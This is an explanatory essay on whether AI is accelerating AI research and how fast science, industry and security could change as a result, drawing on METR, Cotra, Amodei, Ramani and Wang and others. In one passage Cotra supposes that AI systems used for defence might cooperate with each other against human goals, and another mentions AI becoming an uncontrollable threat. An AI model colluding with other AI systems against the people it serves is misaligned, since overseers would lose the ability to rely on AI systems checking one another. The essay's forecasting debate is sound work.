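METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

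When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case comparing them would be misleading and the higher figure could be right. Anthropic's and Epoch's indexes may also measure different things. Todd compared them earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and his best guess was that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. He thinks coding by agents matters more for starting a feedback loop, which would be a reason to watch Anthropic's index.

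METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the present acceleration, perhaps 80%, but is substantially uncertain about this and thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation. Reasoning models are another candidate, since Epoch AI found in April that they had driven the acceleration on three of its four measures. But they first appeared in late 2024, well inside METR's comparison period, so they should have raised the earlier pace as well as the recent one.

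Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to state its main conclusions and to say where they depended on redacted material. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

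METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers therefore do not know how hard it would have been for METR to see the limits that critics describe. A shortage of large experiments, for instance, might not show until AI had multiplied the number of ideas to test.

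Mowshowitz grants that anyone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Including unreleased internal models makes a lasting change of pace look more likely. A jump, unlike a change of pace, speeds up progress only temporarily. If an index normally rises by 15 points a year and one unusually good idea adds another 15, progress doubles that year but returns to 15 points the next.

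Anthropic's account had been more cautious. In its public August report, the company said AI had sped up research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

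### From twice the progress to ten times the researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that it has made them about ten times faster. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

To explain "tenfold", Cotra asks readers to picture every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is a larger speedup than a company would usually get from ten times the staff, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the same quantity. By its definition, AI makes a company's researchers four times as fast if the company would be equally happy to have no AI but have its technical staff do four hours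 of work in every hour, meetings included.

Cotra begins with the fact that effective compute is software multiplied by training compute, so the growth rates of the two add up. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, software has to supply all of the extra growth. Suppose software supplied a share $s$ of past progress and the overall pace has risen by a factor $a$. Then software progress has sped up by

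$$m = 1 + \frac{a-1}{s}$$

With $a$ at 2, $m$ is 3 if $s$ is a half and 2.5 if $s$ is two thirds. These match Cotra's range of 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the exact size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are unknown. This step assumes that a point on Anthropic's index always represents the same proportional gain in effective compute. If a point now represents a smaller gain than before, the index can rise twice as fast without effective compute doing so.

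She then assumes that research labor and experiment compute matter equally and combine with an elasticity of exactly 1. Doubling labor alone then multiplies progress by the square root of 2. Working backwards, labor has to speed up by the square of $m$, which is between 4 and 9. This also assumes that experiment compute has grown no faster than usual. If labor's weight is $w$ instead of a half, the uplift is $m^{1/w}$, so a weight of one third gives a cube:

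| Overall progress, compared with the old pace | Software progress | Researcher speed-up, labor's weight 1/2 | Researcher speed-up, labor's weight 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times | 343 times |
| 10 times | 19 times | 361 times | about 6,900 times |

All rows assume that software supplied half of past progress. The estimate is very sensitive to the starting figure. METR's lower benchmark result of 1.4 implies that researchers work about three times as fast, while a figure of 2 implies nine times as fast. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the speedup falls from nine times to about seven.

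The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, and the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI has to help more and more to sustain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate of the required speed-up from between 4 and 9 to about 10. To check this, suppose software normally doubles once a year and each extra doubling requires twice as much labor. After six months at twice or three times the normal pace, software is half a doubling or one full doubling ahead of the old trend. The required speed-up then rises to between about 6 and 18, so 10 is a fair guess given her other assumptions. She considers it very uncertain.

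Thomas Kwa gave a much lower number in a METR note (2026). He guessed that overall research progress would double when researchers became about 3.5 times as fast. Much of the gap may exist because he and Cotra are estimating different kinds of progress. If Kwa means software progress alone, the comparable figure from Cotra's second step is four times, which is close to his. Her higher number also requires software to make up for training compute that hasn't sped up.

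### What the people doing the work report

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as fast, which Cotra notes is surprisingly close to her own estimate. But such reports are unreliable, which makes the match less impressive. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said that AI made them a median of 3 times as fast but raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR had some doubts about even those figures. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from Mythos in the spring, Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that the gain was equivalent to working four times as fast.

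Counting code has similar problems. METR's *Notes* mention Anthropic's report that its contributors merge 8 times as much code per day as before AI, from which Kwa infers that individual researchers are more than twice as productive. He also lists reasons why the amount of code could overstate the gain. AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same job. Much of the new code may be for low-priority projects that nobody would have done before, and may be worth 5% to 20% as much as normal code. Researchers may also enjoy producing code that contributes nothing to their research.

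Patel cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1% in February. He also cites OpenAI, where the 10% of researchers who use AI most increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. OpenAI's figure measures spending, so it shows that researchers want more agents, but not how much the agents accomplish.

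If the 26% of work that Anthropic says Claude led took no time, and everything else went at its old speed, researchers would be only about 1.35 times as fast. To reach Cotra's tenfold speed-up, they would have to do the remaining 74% more than seven times as fast, with AI assisting but not leading. This is possible, particularly as Claude's share was rising quickly and METR stayed until the end of October. But it means that most of the claimed gain comes from human-led work, where the speed-up is hardest to measure and people still make the decisions.

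Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from Claude's share of the work and expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. In February, a simple model by Kwa put 99% automation at around 2032. Kwa's date now looks too late, but a straight extrapolation may give dates that are too early, since Claude presumably took over the easiest work first.

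Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive conclusion is superintelligence within a year. Under her assumptions, doubling the pace of progress a second time, from twice the old rate to four times, would require researchers to go from 9 times their original speed to 49, and higher still once the easier ideas were gone. Staff estimates of the speed-up rose from 4 times in the spring to 12 in November. If those estimates were exaggerated by the same factor both times, and researchers kept speeding up at that rate, they would reach the second doubling in about eleven months, before allowing for harder ideas. With labor's weight at one third, the speed-up would have to go from 27 times to 343, which would take about sixteen months.

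## How fast could science and industry move if AI did the thinking?

If AI research speeds up as much as Cotra and Patel expect, the next limit may be in laboratories, factories and building sites. In February 2026, Cotra proposed a way to compare people's expectations of how fast physical technology would then improve. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft. She then measures how much progress each calendar year would bring, in years of progress at the average pace people achieved over the past 20 years.

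Cotra describes three answers. On the fast view, AI speeds up AI research until, within months, it produces AI far more capable than any person. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, then advances by centuries within months or even days. On the slow view, the acceleration needs robots and AI to take over the physical work behind AI, including chip-making, so the number rises steeply over several years. People would also see changes in industry before AI could do all of science. On the third view, the number stays close to one. AI might make research modestly faster, or just keep it going at a pace that people alone could no longer sustain. Cotra thinks most people who doubt that AI threatens human survival hold this third view.

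The rate of progress determines how large a technological lead a country gains from being ahead in AI. If technology advances by 400 years per calendar year, a six-month lead in AI amounts to 200 years of technological progress. At ten years per calendar year, the same lead amounts to five years. These rates are averages, and progress would vary widely between fields. A laboratory can put a new battery through hundreds of charging cycles in a few months, but a probe takes years to reach Jupiter.

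### Amodei's five limits

Anthropic's chief executive falls between Cotra's first and third answers. Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He then asks how much more intelligence would help if everything else stayed the same. An air force that is short of planes gains little from extra pilots, and he lists five things that could run short in a similar way once intelligence is plentiful:

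- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another
- data, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas but too few measurements to choose between them
- complexity, which makes chaotic systems hard for anyone to predict
- human constraints, such as laws, habits and the behavior of governments
- the laws of physics

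Amodei expects most of these limits to loosen with time and considers only the laws of physics absolute. For example, AI might invent a laboratory method that replaces an animal experiment, or help design a better system of clinical trials.

For biology, he predicted that AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, which is about ten on Cotra's measure. He argues that perhaps one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress, and that most of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things. A small number of people make them, often several each, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. For example, scientists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

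The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks, because part of the delay came from a shortage of data, the second limit on Amodei's own list. For most of those 25 years, nobody knew what the system was for. Biologists worked it out after noticing that parts of it matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see only once enough viruses had been sequenced. Repeated discoveries by the same people are also ambiguous evidence, because a famous laboratory attracts the best students and equipment.

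Amodei is very skeptical that AI could fit 100 years of biology into one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years' worth in 5 to 10 years, which is at least as fast on average. The longer period allows many rounds of experiments instead of very few. If he is right, Cotra's number could be small in the first year and enormous by the tenth, even if AI stopped improving.

In the essay, Amodei thought the country of geniuses could arrive as early as 2026. In a later interview on Patel's podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he put it just a few years away. AI has since met one of the essay's tests by proving unsolved theorems, but its failures at research judgment suggest that his period of 5 to 10 years has not begun.

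Amodei's company, Anthropic, has since published lower estimates for laboratory science in *How scientists use Claude* (2026), which includes scenarios for how much AI could speed up research. In one scenario, according to Radar Digital's news summary *Anthropic* (2026), AI does all the non-physical work while research budgets stay the same. Output then rises 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields, but only three- to fourfold in biology, chemistry and materials science, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If scientists widely adopted today's AI, the estimated gain would be about twofold in computing and 1.4-fold in chemistry. All of these figures are model estimates, not observed gains.

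The two forecasts for biology are closer than they seem. Anthropic's model doesn't fully account for the quality of hypotheses, while Amodei's argument is mostly about quality because he expects better scientists to find better tools. If better hypotheses made each project three times as valuable, the model's three- to fourfold rise in output would be worth about as much as his tenfold speed-up. But nobody has measured how much better AI's hypotheses would be, and the model also leaves out some equipment and material costs, which would reduce the gain.

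### What laboratories reported in 2026

Scientists already use AI heavily, but mostly for work done on a screen. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that would speed up the same work by about 18% at most. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

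Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026), reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. Among those who save time with AI, 46% spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output.

We'd expect a growing backlog if AI helps more with producing ideas than with testing them. The backlog would also grow if AI suggested many poor ideas that nobody should test. A longer list of ideas can be useful even if the number of tests stays the same, because researchers can pick the best ten out of a hundred instead of the best ten out of twenty, provided they can tell which ideas are good. The survey therefore supports the claim that testing limits how many results scientists get, but it gives little evidence about whether the results are getting better. Codreanu and colleagues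 also recruited through online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen users of AI.

Scientists' expectations of AI are much higher than the measured gains. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. Yet reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic similarly found that generating ideas and hypotheses makes up only 4.2% of scientific sessions in Claude, although the scientists it surveyed consider this the most important activity for new discoveries.

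Robots could take over some of the physical work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that laboratories can automate only a limited range of experiments so far, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. Automated laboratories can also be too expensive for most researchers.

AI can design new proteins, but laboratory tests are still needed to find out which ones work. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) presented small proteins meant to bind to five targets. GPT-6.2 designed their shapes, and specialized models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), reports that 35 of the 322 designs, or about 11%, bound their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model,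 reported 19%, though hit rates depend heavily on the choice of target. When GPT-6 instead redesigned parts of existing antibodies, about two thirds of the new versions still bound.

A higher hit rate would save more money than time. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory has to test 26 designs for a 95% chance of at least one success. Doubling the hit rate cuts this to 13, but the laboratory can test 26 designs side by side about as quickly as 13. Binding is also an early step. A drug has to reach its target inside the body without affecting anything else, and researchers can check this only with much slower tests.

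Searching existing data is faster still. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that the system's function was still unknown in early October. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, and thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts. Even if Claude worked alone, the 21 hours cover only the search. Someone still has to find out in a laboratory what the enzymes do, although a few weeks without an answer doesn't suggest the work is unusually hard.

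### How long trials and factories take

The slowest steps come after the laboratory, when a company has to test a drug on patients or build a plant:

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Phase 1 trial, mainly of safety | several months |
| Phase 2 trial, a first look at whether the drug works | several months to two years |
| Phase 3 trial, a large comparison | one to four years |
| Standard review by the US drug regulator | about a year |
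| Ordinary factory in China | 10 to 12 months, or 6 to 9 at best |
| Ordinary factory in most Western countries | two years or more |
| Chip factory | two to four years |

Including the gaps between phases, testing a single drug on patients often takes six to eight years. For Amodei's forecast to hold, this would have to fall to about one year. He expects drug developers to need "a few tries", and his window of 5 to 10 years has room for five one-year tries but at most one seven-year try.

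He argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect the benefit. Small benefits do require large trials. If a drug raises the recovery rate from 50% to 55%, a trial needs about 1,600 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, but if it raises the rate to 90%, about 20 per group are enough. But a trial that small would almost certainly miss a side effect that harms one patient in a thousand. A smaller trial is also no quicker if the benefit takes years to show.

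Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID as an example of fast trials. Regulators approved them in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. Such speed was unusually easy because the virus was so common that enough volunteers caught it within months to show that the vaccines worked. A trial of a vaccine against a rare disease would take much longer to reach the same number of cases. Drugs against aging are even harder to test, since the effects of aging take decades to appear. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of aging, which would let researchers judge a drug without waiting to see how long people live.

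Treatments designed by AI could also raise new problems for regulators. Dasey, in *AI Acceleration Has Natural Speed Bumps* (2025), imagines an AI that designs a different combination of cancer drugs for each patient. A regulator would have to decide whether to approve each combination, the method or the AI system itself, and Dasey expects that writing rules for such cases would take years. But this delay might occur only once, because if regulators approved the method, thousands of later combinations could reach patients without separate trials.

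Chip factories take years to build. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there in late 2024. Chan and colleagues cite these long construction times as a reason to expect software to drive any early explosion in AI progress. AI could still improve chips without new plants, because existing plants can usually make a new design within a few months of receiving it. Increasing the total supply of chips or developing a new generation of manufacturing equipment would take longer.

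### Robots that build robots

The case for very fast industrial growth starts from the scarcity of labor. If a country doubles its machines but not its workforce, output typically rises by only about a quarter, because there are too few workers to run the extra machines. Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit. Doubling the machines and robots together would roughly double output, and some of that output could go into building more of both. The economy's doubling time would then depend on how quickly this industrial system could build a copy of itself.

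Researchers call this an industrial explosion. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* (2026), Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason to agree is that software needs new ideas to progress, whereas a robot factory can double its output just by building a second factory. Any improvement in technology then makes the next doubling faster.

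Davidson and MacAskill divide the explosion into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers, so growth could speed up before good robots exist. In the second, fully automated factories reproduce themselves. In the third, manufacturers can place individual atoms precisely. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week.

History offers a little support for such a short doubling time. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, divides human history into three eras, with doubling times of about 250,000 years for foraging, 1,000 years for farming and 15 years for industry. The doubling time fell 250-fold and then 67-fold. A similar fall from today's 15 years would bring it to between three weeks and three months. But this pattern rests on only two changes and provides no mechanism for a third. Living things are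 better evidence that fast doubling is physically possible. Duckweed, a small pond plant, can double its mass in about two days, though unlike an industrial economy it doesn't have to produce steel or microchips.

Industry can grow quickly despite long construction times if each round of building is large. If chip factories take three years to build, but industry can build seven new ones for every existing one in that time, capacity grows eightfold in three years, which is the same as doubling every year. Doubling every week for three years would require about $10^{47}$ new factories for each existing one, so it is possible only with much faster ways of building.

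The starting point is also very small. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but they consider this growth unreliable because the numbers were tiny and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. They then ask what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work and demand exploded at the end of 2027:

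- An output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 looks clearly achievable.
- An output of 5 to 10 million is plausible if several waves of factories finish on schedule.
- Anything above 15 million would require unusual luck.

The tightest constraint on parts is the supply of precision gears for the robots' joints. The world now makes enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable gear were used for them. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand production 10- to 30-fold under strong demand. Making ten million humanoids a year would also take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Wartime production shows that rapid expansion is possible but rarely immediate. In the Second World War, American fighter plane production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year, while synthetic rubber took four years to become a full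 industry even with enormous government funding.

These estimates are for an expansion run by ordinary engineers and managers, and they mostly leave out robots that help build robots, so they are a better guide to the first few years than to later ones. Ten million humanoids each working 140 hours a week would do as much work as 35 million full-time workers, or about 1% of the world's workforce. Matching the whole workforce would take between six and seven more doublings, which is nearly seven years if the robot population doubles every year and nearly seven weeks if it doubles every week.

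Growth on Earth would eventually run into limits. Sunlight delivers about 9,000 times as much energy to the planet as people currently use, so energy use could double about 13 times before exceeding that supply. People would presumably object long before solar panels covered all the land and ocean. But even half as many doublings would make the economy about a hundred times the size of today's, at today's energy efficiency.

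### The pace of organizations

Kapoor and colleagues call the view that superintelligence will overcome whatever slows change down "technological determinism". They say this view often ignores the organizations, regulators and customers that new technology depends on, and they link to Amodei's essay as an example of such thinking among AI executives. But the essay includes human constraints among its five limits and discusses clinical trials at length, so the description fits it poorly. Their actual disagreement with Amodei is about how quickly those constraints would give way.

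But Kapoor and colleagues also criticize people who treat such constraints as fixed. If clinical trials take years, they say, the next step is to ask whether testing could be faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulations or changing how regulators work. Their position is therefore harder to use as a forecast of slow change, because AI's benefits will arrive sooner if the reforms they favor succeed.

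The slow spread of electric motors in factories gives good reason to expect delays in adopting AI. Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and only about half by 1919. Factory owners already had steam engines that drove every machine through shafts and belts. To get the full benefit of electricity, they had to give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in this respect, and expect adoption to lag decades behind invention in fields where mistakes endanger people.

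The comparison works best for AI that needs people to reorganize around it. A motor couldn't redesign the factory it powered, whereas an AI that does everything a remote employee can do might fit into existing jobs and also plan the reorganization. New companies could use AI from the start and win customers from older ones. This would matter less where a company needs a license or public trust to operate. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which still meet resistance even though they are safer than human drivers.

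Slow adoption mainly delays AI's effects, but it could also slow AI progress. AI companies pay for chips partly with revenue from customers, and they need permits for data centers and power lines. These delays would lengthen the takeoff on Cotra's slow view, where progress depends on automating the physical production of AI, but on her fast view the software explosion would be over before they mattered much.

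### When AI might outperform most professionals

All of these estimates start from the moment when AI can do the thinking, and forecasts of that moment differ by decades. They also describe different milestones:

| Who | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies | a few years away |
| Patel | AI that at least matches the best human experts in every field | by 2030 |
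| Scientists surveyed by Anthropic | AI that can carry out entire research projects on its own | about 40% say by 2030, 64% by 2035 and 16% never |
| Panel of experts and superforecasters | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for the median expert and 2047 for the median superforecaster |

The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The dates are conditional on AI reaching the milestone this century, so they don't reflect any doubt that it will.

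Patel's standard, matching the best expert in a field, is harder to meet than the panel's, which is beating nine professionals out of ten. Yet Patel's date is 20 years earlier, so the different standards can't easily explain the gap. Part of the explanation may be that an occupation includes more than expertise. For example, an AI might know more law than any lawyer and still be worse at calming a frightened client.

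The word "every" may matter more. Suppose there are 300 such occupations, and by some date AI has a 99% chance of having passed the human standard in each. If those chances were independent, AI would have only about a 5% chance of having passed in all 300. They are far from independent, since an improvement in AI usually helps with many jobs at once. But a single occupation in which AI still falls short is enough to delay the milestone, so a forecaster could expect AI to surpass professionals in most occupations by 2032 and still agree with the panel on 2050.

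Most of the scientists in Anthropic's survey work in the life and health sciences and already use AI, so they are not a neutral sample either. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing AI agents on open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the tests as models improve, which should give evidence about the 2030 forecasts sooner than waiting for the last occupation to be automated.

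The panel gave its dates in April and May 2026, before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and might give earlier ones now. But a proof is far easier to check than most professional work, so this result should change forecasts for the slowest occupation less than forecasts for the average one.

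## Can AI have large effects before it masters the hardest problems?

In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang argue that the hardest problems for AI limit how much it can transform the economy. Output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown by more than 3% a year for long, even with steam engines, electricity and computers. Ramani and Wang doubt that AI will sustain faster growth while it still can't do some essential work, which would mean that the last few occupations it learns matter more than all the earlier ones.

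### Why the remaining tasks hold back total output

In their example, an economy produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy might only double in size, because essays can't substitute for buildings.

We get roughly that figure if half the workers start in each sector and people always want essays and buildings in the same proportion. The original output now takes 50.5% of the original labor, with 50% for the buildings and 0.5% for the essays. If the spare writers retrain as builders, the economy can produce 1.98 times as much of both. Making writing another 100 times faster would add only 1%.

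This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy. The economist William Baumol described the effect in the 1960s, and it fits recent history fairly well. Factories and farms became much more productive, so televisions and food got cheaper. Health care and education still needed a lot of labor, and they took a growing share of people's income. Ramani and Wang think invention works the same way. If AI summarizes every paper instantly but people still have to move fluids between test tubes by hand, the lab work limits how soon the next paper can be written.

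The argument is right about which tasks matter most for total output. If people still had to do 10% of all work, Amdahl's law would again limit the rise in output to tenfold. If AI then took over nine tenths of that remaining work, output could rise another tenfold, so automating this further 9% of all work could multiply output by as much as automating the first 90%.

But a tenfold rise in output would be enormous. It would take 78 years at 3% annual growth, and doing it in 20 years would require average growth of about 12% a year. The hardest problems would still limit output, but at a level to which no earlier invention had raised it so quickly. The more immediate obstacle would be moving nine out of ten workers into the jobs that AI couldn't do.

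Total output can also grow slowly for reasons unrelated to AI's ability. The Gradient's essay suggests that people may pay extra for things because a person made them, much as they still watch human chess players. If so, human teachers and performers would take a growing share of spending even if AI could do their jobs.

Ramani and Wang also answer the objection that AI could automate AI research first and then solve everything else. They call this a narrow path because many of the same hurdles apply to AI research. This route looks more plausible now than it did in 2023, because AI already seems to be speeding up AI research while it remains poor at much other work.

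### The first drastic effect and the last automated job

In their 2025 debate, Cotra and Narayanan disagreed about which milestone to watch. Cotra accepts that replacing the last human job will take a long time, because it depends on the most cautious adopters in fields such as medicine and law. She is more interested in where something drastic happens first. She worries especially about harmful and illegitimate uses, because regulation and customers' preferences don't restrain criminals the way they do hospitals.

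AI can have drastic effects decades before it masters the hardest problems. Suppose that AI masters 100 fields in random order, one every six months, finishing after 50 years, and that five of those fields are dangerous. If mastering any one of the five is enough for a drastic effect, we should expect the first such effect after about 8 years. If a drastic effect requires all five, we should expect it after about 42 years, not long before AI masters the last field.

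Ramani and Wang's view is close to the second case. They write that scenarios in which AI becomes an uncontrollable threat to humanity "must clear the same difficult hurdles" as an economic transformation. This is plausible for an AI trying to operate without people, because it would need power stations, chip factories and robots to maintain them. It is much less plausible for an AI, or a person using one, that is only trying to do damage. If an economy depends on ten services, perfecting nine of them does little to raise output, but stopping any one can halt the whole economy. Most failures stay local because spare capacity and quick repairs offer some protection.

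AI does best on tasks whose results can be checked, so it will probably acquire dangerous skills early if they can be practised on a computer, and later if they require a laboratory or an army.

Narayanan expects AI's effects on the world to build up over decades, whatever happens inside AI companies. He also expects defenses to improve alongside attacks. If weak models spread first, people can build defenses against them and strengthen those defenses as the models improve. He thinks some attempts to keep AI away from dangerous uses could backfire, because if they ever failed, people would face a powerful system without having practised on weaker ones. He says the world is already in a terrible position on pandemics without AI, and it is unclear how much AI adds to the risk.

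Cotra has two doubts about this. Defenders would use AI too, but AI systems might cooperate with each other instead of keeping each other in check if their goals conflicted with ours. And companies might use AI almost entirely for research and put little effort into products, so outsiders would not encounter the intermediate versions. Narayanan finds that unlikely because he thinks AI has to learn through use. But he said he would change his mind about a lot if AI companies were letting AI lead teams, handle purchasing and move large sums of money.

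The immune system works only if weak attacks come well before strong ones, so his case for defenses relies on his case for gradual progress. He calls slow takeoff "core to my thinking". The defenses' reliance on early, weak attacks is a reason to prefer a slow takeoff, but not an extra reason to expect one.

### How a small edge can decide a contest

How much an invention adds to total output depends on how much better it is than the alternative. Ramani and Wang cite the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that railroads did little for growth because canals and roads were almost as good. In a contest, however, a competitor who is only slightly better can win everything.

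Gwern gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1% or 2% of waste from its routes. If its profits are 4% of revenue, cutting its costs by 2% raises them by almost half. The economy as a whole saves very little, but the company can undercut its rivals.

Repetition makes a small edge more reliable. Suppose one side has a 55% chance of winning each round, and whoever wins more rounds wins the contest:

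| Number of independent rounds | Chance that the stronger side wins the contest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

In 101 rounds, the stronger side wins about 55.5 on average, five more than an even split. Luck typically shifts the total by about five rounds either way, so the weaker side wins more rounds only about one time in six. With more rounds, the advantage grows faster than the effect of luck.

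But real rounds are rarely independent. If one strategic decision settles about nine rounds at once, 101 rounds work roughly like 11 independent ones, and the chance of winning falls from 84% to 63%. Some of the most important contests, such as wars, also happen too rarely for a small edge to add up across them. A war may include thousands of small engagements, but these aren't independent because they share the same generals, weapons and supply lines.

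Rivals can get AI as well. If the weaker side catches up after 50 rounds and the remaining 51 are even, the side that started ahead wins about 69% of the time. It keeps part of its advantage because the early wins still count. The sooner rivals can copy or buy the same AI, the less a small edge helps. A slow takeoff would probably give them more time to do so between improvements.

Some contests are easier for one side because it has to win only once. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If AI makes attempts easy to repeat, making more of them can matter as much as making better ones. Narayanan thinks this common argument for an attacker's advantage is too simple, because defenders can automate their own searches for weaknesses and use several layers of protection. Three layers that each fail 1% of the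 time would all fail together only once in a million attempts if the failures were independent, but they might not be, since one stolen administrator's password might get through all three.

### Computer security in 2026

Computer security is a useful test of these arguments because AI is much better suited to some parts of it than to others. Finding a software flaw is largely checkable, since a researcher can often demonstrate the flaw on a computer, but repairing it in thousands of organizations takes staff, money and a willingness to risk breaking something. In 2025 Narayanan thought that security was in fairly good shape, but he said that a shift in advantage towards attackers would persuade him that some level of AI ability might be too dangerous.

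*100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites one count of 97,664 recorded security flaws for 2026 by 14 November, more than double the 48,150 in all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck thinks researchers found most of the 2026 flaws with AI's help. If that is right, AI doubled the output of vulnerability research in less than a year without first having to master the rest of security. This supports the view that large effects can come from wherever AI is strongest.

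At first, attackers made little use of the extra flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares the number of flaws newly exploited with the number newly published. This ratio fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, but exploited ones rose by only 10%. About 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, almost the same number as in earlier periods. This supports Ramani and Wang. Attackers already had more flaws than they could use, so finding more helped them little while something else was scarce, perhaps the time it takes to choose and exploit targets.

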